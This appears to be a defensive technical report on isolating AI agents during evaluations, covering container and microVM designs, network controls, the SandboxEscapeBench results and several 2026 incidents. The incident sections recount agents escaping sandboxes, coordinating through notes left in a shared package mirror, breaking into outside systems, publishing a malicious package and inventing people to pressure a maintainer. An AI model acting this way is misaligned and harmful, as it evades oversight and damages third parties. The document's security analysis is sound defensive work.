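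How much an agent gains by becoming root depends on whether the operator has set up user namespaces. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Breaking Container Isolation* explains that root in a Docker container is also root on the host unless these namespaces map it to an ordinary account there. The container's other restrictions normally prevent a process from using root privileges on the host, but without the mapping, a process that gets past them has those privileges. iVision notes that Docker recommends the mapping only for containers that must run as root, whereas LXC, another container system, recommends it first. LXC's approach suits an evaluator who expects the agent to become root eventually.

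METR also plans for an agent with root. At the "strict" isolation level of its harness, Hawk, an agent may run as root but without most of root's authority. Programs can't gain privileges they didn't start with, and Hawk overrides any extra privileges that a task's author gave the containers. METR says most tasks run unchanged at this level, but the containers still use a shared kernel.

Inspect doesn't keep the host's kernel up to date either. It checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but not for security updates. The UK AI Security Institute leaves those to the evaluator, who has to patch Docker, the container runtime (the program that sets up and starts containers) and the host's operating system, even when the host is a remote machine.

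### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

One way to protect the host's kernel is to put another program between it and the container. Google's gVisor does this with software that imitates a Linux kernel, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Secure containers with a hypervisor DMZ*. The software is an ordinary executable, written in the programming language Go, that provides the kernel functions a container needs. Engineers call it a user-space kernel because it runs where applications run and lacks a real kernel's control of the hardware.

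When the Python script opens its file in a gVisor container, gVisor intercepts the system call. It checks the permissions itself and keeps its own records of the container's processes, files and network connections. It uses the host's kernel only for things it can't do alone, such as obtaining memory or reading data from the disk, and only through a restricted set of calls.

Suppose the host's kernel has a flaw in an obscure network feature. The agent's request for that feature goes to gVisor, which either has its own version or doesn't support it, so the agent can't reach the flawed code directly. It could look for a flaw in gVisor instead, but exploiting one would give it control only of a process with few permissions on the host, and it would need another flaw to get further.

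gVisor's protection slows down system calls. This barely affects a program that mostly calculates, but one that opens thousands of small files or starts many processes can become much slower. Coding agents do both when they install packages and run test suites. gVisor also doesn't reproduce every Linux feature, so some software fails. In an evaluation, such a failure could look like the agent's mistake, so the evaluator would have to check whether the same task works in an ordinary container.

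The Hansen Partnership blogger, who worked on a rival design called Nabla, disputed the benefit early on. He compared how much of the host's kernel each design exercised. By that measure, gVisor was no better than an ordinary container, because its Go software made so many system calls of its own. He rated Nabla twice as secure as hypervisor isolation.

The comparison is old, and he had an interest in the outcome. It also measured the kernel code that normal workloads run, whereas an attacker cares about the code that a hostile program could reach. Still, he identified a real weakness in the general argument, because a second kernel helps only as much as it narrows access to the first. He also expected that a future version of gVisor could make far fewer calls.

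### Firecracker and Kata: a kernel for each workload

A virtual machine gives the agent its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The Python script's system call goes to that kernel, which handles it as usual. If the agent exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control of the virtual machine. Rutgers University's teaching material on virtual machines describes this as isolation "all the way through the operating system", meaning that even a compromise of the kernel stays inside that machine.

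To reach the host, the agent would have to attack the hypervisor or the software that imitates the guest's hardware, such as its disk and network card. Conventional virtual machine software imitates a wide range of devices, some of them decades old. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed, imitates only a few. That makes its microVMs small and quick to start, and leaves less code for an agent to attack.

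Kata Containers lets evaluators use their existing container images and tools without managing virtual machines separately. It accepts ordinary container images but starts each container, or each group of related containers, inside its own lightweight virtual machine. It can use Firecracker or other virtual machine software.

The table compares these designs with an ordinary container, assuming that the evaluator has configured each one correctly.

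| Design | What handles the agent's system calls | What the agent gains from a flaw there | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | Possibly the whole host | Prompt patching of the host |
| gVisor | A program that imitates a kernel | A process with few permissions on the host | Slower system calls, missing features |
| Firecracker or Kata | A guest kernel in a microVM | One microVM | Extra memory, hardware support for virtualization |
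| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel | One virtual machine | More memory, slower starts, separate images |

The memory adds up because evaluators run many tasks at once. Inspect, for example, runs up to two Docker sandboxes per processor by default. If these were virtual machines, each would need memory for its own kernel. Evaluators who rent cloud servers may also be unable to run virtual machines on them, because those servers are often virtual machines themselves and not all of them can run another hypervisor inside.

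Moving to stronger isolation can also require some rebuilding. Inspect has extensions for full virtual machines through Proxmox and Vagrant, two programs for managing them, but neither accepts the Docker build files that most evaluators have. Evaluators who don't want to run the isolation themselves can rent it. raesene gives the example of AWS Fargate, a service in which the cloud provider isolates the containers.

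Large companies have mostly accepted these drawbacks. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) write that the biggest AI model providers typically isolate code with microVMs or gVisor. Much open-source agent software still relies on standard Docker containers because they are faster and more compatible.

### What a virtual machine does not protect

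Virtual machines on one host still share its processor, memory, cache and devices. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, concludes that both therefore have more access to the host's privileged software than a physically separate machine would. Hypervisors have flaws too, though an agent has less code to search for them.

A more common problem is that the agent may be able to attack other systems without reaching the host. Rutgers University compares a compromised virtual machine to a compromised physical machine inside the organisation, which can attack other systems over the network. When the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models on practice networks for cyberattacks, it isolated them in virtual machines but deliberately gave them internet access. The virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other infrastructure but couldn't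 protect systems outside the institute.

Evaluators can also weaken the isolation themselves by exposing parts of the host. A virtual machine with write access to an important host directory has much the same problem as a container with that access. Similarly, a separate kernel doesn't help if the agent can use a control socket to send commands to the Docker service on the host.

### The NCSC's advice

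Marchand and colleagues report that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that standard container runtimes, which rely on the kernel to separate workloads, generally don't provide a strong enough boundary on their own. For strong separation, the NCSC recommends isolation by a hypervisor "as a bare minimum", with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

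The inner container is useful even though it is weaker than the virtual machine around it. It can keep an agent away from other files and services in the same virtual machine, and the agent must also defeat it before attacking the hypervisor. MITRE likewise suggests that designers can combine containers and virtual machines.

In August 2026 the NCSC published interim guidance on AI agents. According to the technology adviser Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, it was responding to several recent incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised or intended. The NCSC wants organisations to start by deciding how much autonomy an agent needs. A person may approve each action, supervise the agent more loosely, or let it act alone. The more freely it acts, the stronger the technical controls should be.

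Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards in the model or the agent's software. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends using a robust sandbox and separating the environment where the agent runs commands from both the supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls and escape.

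The NCSC's guidance sets out a scale for isolating computing resources, from running an agent alongside other workloads with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Evaluators usually let an agent run commands without approval, and they sometimes switch off safeguards on purpose to see what a model can do. The NCSC's reasoning implies that they need isolation towards the upper end of the scale.

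NVIDIA similarly recommends separating the kernel of a coding agent's sandbox from the host's with a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine, because coding agents run arbitrary code by design.

### How SandboxEscapeBench tests the boundary

Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well agents can break out of containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, uses two nested sandboxes, a container inside a virtual machine. The evaluators put a file with a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container. The agent's commands run in the container, where it has no legitimate way to read the file. If the agent submits the exact string, the evaluators count an escape.

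An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, separate from the computer that runs Inspect. The researchers therefore used the arrangement the NCSC recommends, a container within a virtual machine, to test the container safely.

They planted a known weakness in each of 18 tasks, across three layers:

- **Orchestration (four tasks):** weaknesses in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, such as accounts with too many permissions.
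- **Engine and runtime (eight tasks):** misconfigured containers, containers with excess privileges, and unpatched runtime software.
- **Kernel (six tasks):** weak separation from the host's processes, and unpatched flaws in the kernel.

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it, and two other experts gave similar ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour. The hardest should take one to two hours, according to AISI's March 2026 summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

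The agent had a shell, the standard command-line utilities, a network connection and, in most tasks, root privileges in the container. The researchers told the agent it was in a container and had to escape, but not which weakness they had planted. Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per attempt.

### The first results

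The larger models did well on levels 1 and 2, which include privileged containers, writable host directories and exposed control sockets. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts (confidence interval 26% to 56%). Neither succeeded at level 4 or 5.

Smaller models could often exploit a simple misconfiguration but struggled with longer exploits. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of all attempts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5. Success rates also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. Many attempts cost around a dollar, and a low success rate gives an evaluator little assurance if an agent can try repeatedly.

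Willingness as well as skill affected the scores. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. It stopped before running out of tokens in 92% of its failures, and it requested authorisation or partially refused in nearly half of its attempts. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they can't confirm this. If it was able to continue but declined to, its score understates its ability.

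In another test, the researchers told Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 which weakness each task contained. Both improved sharply with small token budgets, so finding the weakness was much of the difficulty at that stage. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5 changed little. More tokens make weaknesses easier to find, so an evaluator who hopes that an agent won't notice a mistake has less protection when the agent's budget is large.

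### The 2026 update

Newer models surpassed these results within months. Marchand and colleagues added runs with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. AISI's earlier statement that no model had solved the hardest tasks is now out of date.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 isn't equal, since Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens. The updated paper also gives Opus 4.5's rate in this comparison as 56% instead of 49%. It doesn't explain the difference, but the higher figure is probably the share of tasks solved at least once, since 10 of 18 would give 56%.

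Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its attempts, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all of them. The agent had typically crashed the container or virtual machine while trying to exploit a weakness. Crashes also accounted for about two-thirds of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and nearly half of GPT-5.5's.

The researchers count a crash as a failed escape because, in practice, it would attract attention and end the agent's work. The average success rates for the hardest tasks may therefore understate the models' skill. The risk of crashes is also a reason for evaluators to give each agent its own virtual machine, so that a kernel crash ends only that agent's run.

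### Would a stronger boundary have helped?

Sceptics can point out that Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness. Each had a documented fix, and the researchers say that careful configuration would deal with the misconfigurations and prompt patching would deal with the known flaws. A well-maintained ordinary container would have had none of them. Sceptics can therefore argue that the results support better maintenance, which is cheaper than a virtual machine for every agent.

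One reply is that maintenance fails even when specialists do it. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Some of these used default login credentials left in the virtual machine. The researchers closed the routes only afterwards.

Unknown flaws are a more serious problem for the sceptics, because nobody can patch a flaw that hasn't been found. The benchmark leaves such flaws out to keep its tasks fixed. Marchand and colleagues cite an agent that discovered a new vulnerability in the database SQLite, and tests on open-source projects in which agents found 34 previously unknown flaws. An agent that found one in the host's kernel might escape even an up-to-date container. In a microVM, the same discovery would give the agent control of only the guest system.

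The benefit of a microVM differs between the planted weaknesses:

| Class of weakness | Effect of putting the container in a microVM |
|---|---|
| Unpatched kernel | The agent gains the guest's kernel, not the host's |
| Excess privilege in the container | The extra powers apply to the guest |
| Unpatched container runtime | The agent gains only the guest, if the runtime is inside it |
| Host directory or control socket exposed to the agent | Little, if the evaluator exposes it to the guest as well |
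| Account with too many permissions in Kubernetes | Little, if the agent can still use the account |

The upper three rows support the case for stronger isolation, and the lower two show where it also requires careful configuration. This is an inference from how the designs work. Marchand and colleagues didn't run the tasks against gVisor or Kata, and they excluded hypervisor escapes, so their scores don't measure how often an agent could break out of a virtual machine.

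*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found that researchers test isolation designs and fine-grained permission systems against attackers but almost never compare the two with each other on a shared benchmark. An evaluator choosing between a microVM and tighter permissions therefore has little evidence about which gives more protection for the same effort.

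The success rates also don't measure how likely an agent is to escape during ordinary work. The researchers told the models to escape, planted something for them to find, and did not monitor for attacks. A model repairing a code base may never look for a way to escape, and monitoring might catch one that does.

Every task had the same standard set of utilities, so evaluators can't use the benchmark to measure how much any of them contributed. The smaller models did worse on tasks that required compiling code, among other things, and an agent without a compiler might have found those tasks harder. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the tasks with different images but the same weaknesses and token budgets.

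## The case for controlling the network and shared services

A download client is useless in a container with no network, and an agent with open internet access can write a short program to replace a missing client. Some people therefore argue that evaluators should worry less about which network programs an image contains and more about what those programs can reach.

A network rule enforced outside the container applies to every program inside it, including any the agent writes during the run. Evaluators need such a rule even when the agent runs in a virtual machine, because a virtual machine doesn't stop attacks over the network. Docker's *Network policies* describes microVMs as the primary isolation for Docker's agent sandboxes and network rules as one additional layer.

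The same reasoning applies to the servers a container may contact. A package manager that can reach only one internal server is still risky if the agent can make that server contact the rest of the internet.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What still crosses the boundary | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Use the files and programs already in the container | Commands, output and files that the harness transfers | The harness and the isolation from the host |
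| Named destinations only | Contact the listed hosts | Whatever fits in a permitted request, and the reply | The filter and every listed host |
| Internal package mirror | Install the packages the mirror supplies | Requests to the mirror, packages, and possibly traffic the mirror relays | The mirror's software, accounts and own network rules |
| Open internet | Contact any public system | Almost anything | The agent's behaviour, and monitoring fast enough to stop it |

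The harness can still send commands to an offline container and read its files. In METR's harness, Hawk, this traffic normally goes through Kubernetes rather than the container's own network. An evaluator can therefore keep hidden tests in a second container with no network, where the agent can't reach them but the harness can still use them for scoring.

The model provider can also reopen the network by accident. Some providers run web search or code execution on their own servers, which the container's rules don't cover. METR's *Isolation Levels* tells evaluators to treat these tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk evaluations, unless the evaluation is specifically about them. During the most restricted runs, operators can have requests that use these tools rejected, along with requests that refer to an image or file by its web address, since the provider would have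 to fetch it. The error message doesn't mention the setting that would allow these requests, because the model under test may read it.

An evaluator can give an agent open internet access without exposing the evaluator's own network. In Hawk, for example, an agent with access to the whole internet still can't reach other evaluations, the Kubernetes control service or the cloud metadata service.

### What a list of named destinations leaves open

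Suppose an evaluator allows only the two hosts that serve Python packages. Where the installation supports it, Hawk gives the container a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards approved requests. When the agent's package manager requests a file through the proxy, the proxy checks the host's name against the list, looks up its address, and blocks the connection if the address belongs to a private network. It also accepts only the types of request that normally fetch data, so the agent can download packages but not upload them. METR makes an exception for GitHub that lets an agent copy a repository but not push changes to it.

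This limits exfiltration but doesn't prevent it. METR points out that the address and headers of a fetch request can also carry data. That data leaks only if someone can read it at the other end, which is harder with a package index than with a site that publishes what its users send. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives agents access to everything users have put there, and that agents could send data out through it. A short list of allowed hosts can therefore be riskier than a long one, depending on what outsiders can read and write on each host.

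The filter must also be the only way out. Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables, which the agent's own code can ignore. In Hawk, a program that ignores them can't reach any of the named hosts, because the network rules block every other route. If an evaluator sets the variables but leaves the ordinary connection open, the list restricts only programs that use the proxy.

Docker's names for its settings could cause mistakes. In *Network policies*, "allowlist mode" permits every destination except those an evaluator blocks, the reverse of the usual meaning. A newer Docker page, *Policies*, describes a "Balanced" policy that allows code hosts and package managers by default, and a "Locked Down" policy under which the user must allow each destination.

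A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. If a task needs a private model from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hawk's proxy can add the access token to approved requests after they leave the container. The agent can then use the token without receiving it, unless an approved page repeats the request's headers in its reply. METR therefore tells evaluators to limit the token to specific paths on the site.

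### Why a package mirror is part of the boundary

Before July 2026, OpenAI used internal package mirrors in the service that ran its research containers. According to OpenAI's technical report on that month's incident, the mirrors let agents install packages with less direct external access and made installation more reliable. The main mirror, JFrog's package server Artifactory, had its own internet connection, and agents exploited flaws in it to get online.

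A mirror that fetches packages on demand accepts requests from the agent and sends its own to the internet. If the mirror has a flaw called server-side request forgery, the agent can choose where those outgoing requests go. The firewall allows them because they come from the mirror. The agent can exploit the flaw with almost any program that can make a web request.

Mirrors are complicated software with many such flaws. JFrog's list of security advisories has 43 entries for Artifactory from 27 July to 28 August 2026, compared with eight for the whole of 2024. These entries show how many flaws a widely used mirror can contain before anyone reports them. Much of the increase probably came from people and models looking harder, so it doesn't show that Artifactory is worse than other mirrors.

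In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog calls the speed of repair the leading factor in security and says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Quick repairs are valuable, but they didn't contain the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror on 6 July to fix one flaw, and by 8 July agents were using it to reach the internet again. JFrog also says operators must assume agents will find and use any resource they can access. Rapid7, a security company, likewise counts package mirrors, build systems and the harness as part of the boundary when they sit between an agent and the internet.

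A mirror that serves several runs can connect agents that are supposed to work separately. One agent may leave a file that another reads, or change a stored package that another installs. The evaluator then can't treat the runs as independent, even if neither agent reaches the internet.

### Separate credentials, read-only access and separate instances

If each run has its own credentials, the operator can trace a request to one run and cut that run off without stopping the others. If each account can also see only its own storage, agents normally can't leave notes for each other. OpenAI had given many runs the same credentials, and agents used them to exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. Removing the shared credentials didn't stop the messages. Agents later created message directories through requests that didn't require a login, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident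 and the road ahead* (2026). Separate accounts therefore help only if the mirror also refuses requests without a login.

Read-only access stops ordinary uploads, but a mirror that fetches files on demand still contacts the internet on its users' behalf and stores what it receives. At least two of the flaws JFrog disclosed let a user with only read access to certain repositories make the server contact unintended addresses. Others let users with little or no access put untrusted content into the mirror's cache.

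The operator can also start a separate mirror for each run and delete it afterwards. Agents then share no storage in the mirror, and a package that an agent alters can't reach the next run. A separate mirror can still relay requests if it has an internet connection. The operator can prevent that by loading a fixed set of packages in advance and giving the mirror no outbound access. An agent that took over this mirror would gain little besides the packages, but agents also couldn't install anything the operator had left out.

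Hawk already runs separate instances of other supporting services. Each attempt at a task gets a new disk, its own network rules and its own DNS resolver, the service that looks up network addresses. Each filtering proxy also serves only one attempt.

### How Hawk grants internet access

In Hawk, a person who runs evaluations writes an "eval set", a configuration that lists one or more tasks. Hawk has two isolation levels. At the standard level, each task's own configuration sets what its containers may reach. At the strict level, containers can reach the internet only if the eval set allows it.

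Suppose a task's author opened the whole internet because it made development easier. At the standard level, everyone who runs the task gives the agent the same access, perhaps without noticing. At the strict level, Hawk does not start the task if the eval set allows no internet access. If the eval set names particular hosts, that list replaces the author's. The person running the evaluation, who may be using tasks that somebody else wrote, therefore decides what access the agent gets. One task in an eval set can have a stricter level than the rest, but not a looser one.

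The strict level also runs containers on gVisor or in a microVM. The only exception is for containers that need a GPU, which these hardened runtimes can't provide. Those containers can share the machine's kernel if the evaluator explicitly permits it.

Hawk won't start a strict run unless it can apply all of that level's controls. But it gives no error when a task requests a host that isn't on the eval set's list. The agent's connections simply fail, and an evaluator could mistake the result for a lack of skill. METR recommends a small trial run first.

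These rules constrain a task's configuration more firmly than its code. A task may include Python code that runs in Hawk's trusted runner, next to the program that calls the model. METR assumes that malicious code there could bypass Hawk's early checks, so Kubernetes checks the final settings of each group of containers again. A compromised runner could still change the network rules, so evaluators have to trust the Python code in the tasks they run.

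Hawk doesn't automatically test the boundary before a run. METR tells evaluators to read the final network settings themselves before a sensitive evaluation. For high-risk runs, it also recommends having a person approve the agent's tool calls, since network rules don't limit what an agent does at the destinations they allow.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by requiring a microVM for every workload in its research container service. It initially gave those workloads no outbound network access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the service.

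In August, OpenAI described a longer-term design, parts of which it was still building. The design accounts for an agent compromising any one workload, supporting service or machine. High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a virtual-machine sandbox. Two separate layers of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure, so an agent that disables the inner layer should still meet the outer one. Other controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network rules.

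Two layers would not have been enough to contain the agent that escaped in July. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it after it had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but it then got out through Artifactory, a package mirror. If both layers have to let a mirror fetch packages, an agent that controls the mirror's requests can get through both. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach. High-risk workloads are not allowed internet access, either directly or through another system, except through a cached service for specific workflows.

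OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states the aim that one compromised workload or service should not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' permanent privileges.

The work delayed training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments on 18 August. OpenAI later said it had restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Because OpenAI introduced the isolation, network rules and extra monitoring at about the same time, other evaluators can't tell from its experience how much each one contributes.

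### Tasks that need live packages or websites

Agents can't do some tasks offline. An agent researching a current topic needs access to websites, and Sivaraman and colleagues found that a coding agent may need packages that weren't evident from its first steps.

Removing the network can also make an agent behave worse. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident were especially likely to probe their training environments when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one training task, a spreadsheet depended on online files that the agent couldn't open, and the agent tried to exploit the package mirror to get them. Evaluators who take a task offline should check that the agent can still complete it.

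If the evaluator knows which packages a task needs, the simplest solution is to include them in the image. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect can run from prebuilt images on a machine with no connection to a registry, although some installations need to download Inspect's own tools beforehand. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a sandbox that starts with internet access, downloads what it needs, and loses the connection before the untrusted process starts. Neither approach works for a package that the agent chooses partway through the task. For that, the evaluator can use a well-stocked mirror with no internet connection, or allow read requests to a few package registries and accept that some data could leak through those requests.

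Saved copies of web pages are safer than live sites, and they work for questions that don't need current information. OpenAI lets its cached service fetch live pages for some lower-risk workloads, which it approves case by case. A cache that fetches pages on request has the same weakness as a mirror. In May 2026, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache, which was intended for reading the web, to create repositories on Hugging Face.

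Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some security experts think tests of the most capable models may need a completely separate environment. This is practical for many hacking evaluations, because the evaluator can supply the target, tools and packages. It is much less practical for testing how well an agent researches the live web, where the evaluator has to rely on supervision or accept a less realistic test.

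## Which programs mattered in the public incidents

The public incidents suggest that removing programs is not the best way to contain an agent. Only one is a fairly clear example of an installed program giving an agent extra power. The program was a browser in OpenAI's training environment, and OpenAI doesn't report that the agent got any further than root. In most of the other incidents, an evaluator had left a connection or a control interface open, or the agents exploited a flaw in a service they needed for their work.

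If the agent could have done the same thing without the program, by writing a short Python script, the program did not supply access and was only a means of using access the agent already had.

### o1 and an exposed control interface

OpenAI described an early case in the system card for its o1 model, published in September 2024. The agent worked from Kali Linux, a distribution that comes with many security-testing tools, and had to break into software running in a second container. A bug in the evaluation's infrastructure kept that container from starting.

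The agent scanned the network for its missing target and found the Docker service's control interface, which a misconfiguration had left accessible. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the hidden string. OpenAI considered this ordinary troubleshooting but also saw an element of power seeking in it, because the agent had acquired more resources when its task proved impossible.

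The agent got all of its access through the Docker interface, so blocking that interface would have stopped it. A network scanner helped the agent find the interface, but a Python script can also try a range of addresses. Leaving the scanner out of the image would have slowed the agent a little.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The model escaped, reached the internet, emailed the researcher and published its exploit online, according to VectorCertain's *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox, Emailed a Researcher* (2026). VectorCertain is promoting a product that it says prevents such escapes, so its press release is a weak source for anything beyond these basic events.

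Anthropic's system card adds that the sandbox was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, and that the model used a multi-step exploit to gain much wider internet access. The card's short account doesn't identify the flaws or the installed programs, so readers can't tell whether a preinstalled utility made a difference. The researchers had asked the model to escape, so the test is evidence of its ability to do so but provides little evidence of how often it would try unprompted.

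Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview used low-level access to other processes to search for users' credentials. A debugger could have sped up that search without giving the model any new permissions.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations in six of these runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents.

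All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges that involved Irregular, an outside evaluation company. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It broke in and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Claude mostly used basic techniques in these incidents, such as trying weak passwords. Any program that could make web requests would have been enough to use the internet connection, which no installed program had provided.

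The remaining run involved package installation, but on other people's computers. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Its main difficulty was opening an account, which required an email address. It spent a long time trying to get a phone number to sign up for email before it found a free provider that didn't require one. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which routinely installs new packages. The package collected credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

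The installer that gave Claude new access was on the scanner, where it ran Claude's code with the security company's credentials. Removing the package manager from Claude's container would not have prevented this, because Claude only needed to write some files and send them to a website.

These figures are now out of date. On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in another evaluation by the same partner. The July search had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

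Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that Claude had been reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator who leaves a connection open by mistake therefore can't rely on the model to notice and stop.

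The technical cause remained the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". Anthropic also searched recent evaluations that it had run in its own sandboxes, and found that models had used various misconfigurations but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

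Anthropic's July report doesn't list the programs installed in the containers. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the commands in that incident.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the pattern across the industry is badly controlled test environments, not frontier models escaping. That fits Anthropic's four incidents but not OpenAI's, in which agents broke through several working controls.

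### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its test on practice networks so that they could download the tools they needed. It ran the challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

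In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine.

The agents worked in Kali Linux, according to NeuralTrust, a security company. If so, they had a large collection of hacking tools from the start. But most of the behaviour AISI describes depended on other things, mainly accounts on public websites and messages to strangers. One agent posted public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

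Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, probably mattered most. An agent used it to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Tor would be much harder than a download client to replace with a short script, because it depends on a network of volunteer-run relays. AISI's summary doesn't say whether Tor was already installed. With an open connection, the agent could have downloaded it anyway.

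The agent's use of Tor also led to its detection. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through the Tor network on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Use of an unusual program can be a helpful warning sign when few legitimate tasks require it, though AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

### OpenAI's package mirror

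The agents in OpenAI's incident had no direct internet connection. OpenAI gave its research containers tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and package installation, and controlled the containers' network access separately. The settings varied between tasks. Packages came from the Artifactory mirror.

The problems began in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May 2026, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and started adding their own, using the package login that many runs shared. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that made the mirror contact the internet for them, relying partly on information from the notes.

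On 26 June, agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. They found another flaw in the mirror, which let them turn the shared login into an administrator's. They could then create accounts on the mirror and run commands on it.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the mirror down on 4 July. While restoring it, OpenAI discovered the break-in, withdrew the shared login from new runs and built the replacement that agents used to get online again on 8 July.

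The following day, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. One was the agent that OpenAI's outbound controls stopped until it went through the mirror. Access to the package service had been more useful for reaching the internet than root on the virtual machine.

On 9 July, agents also broke into a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on the public internet. The container required no login, and the agents obtained a root shell in it. This gave them a second environment with its own programs and network connection, so the contents of OpenAI's image limited them much less.

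Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 of the production machines it uses to process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI first found evidence of its own agents' involvement on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before.

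The mirror could also have carried an agent's code into other containers. Starting on 9 July, an agent got the mirror to store the agent's own image under a trusted image's name. Any container started from that name would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any container did.

Python could send the requests that mattered, which were not ordinary package requests. If OpenAI had removed the package manager but left the mirror reachable, the route would have stayed open.

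### The unpatched kernel

Several of the flaws in the mirror were new, so no patch existed when agents first used them. Patching could have made more difference on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. One of the mirror's containers ran on a machine whose Linux kernel had a recently published flaw. Agents found an existing exploit, adapted it and got root. They then moved on to other systems, including OpenAI's cloud accounts.

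OpenAI considers this incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face and says it didn't contribute to that attack. The incident supports the case for stronger isolation, but the boundary that failed was around the mirror, so a microVM around the agent's own container would have left the mirror's machine just as vulnerable. The mirror needed similar protection, or no route from the agents.

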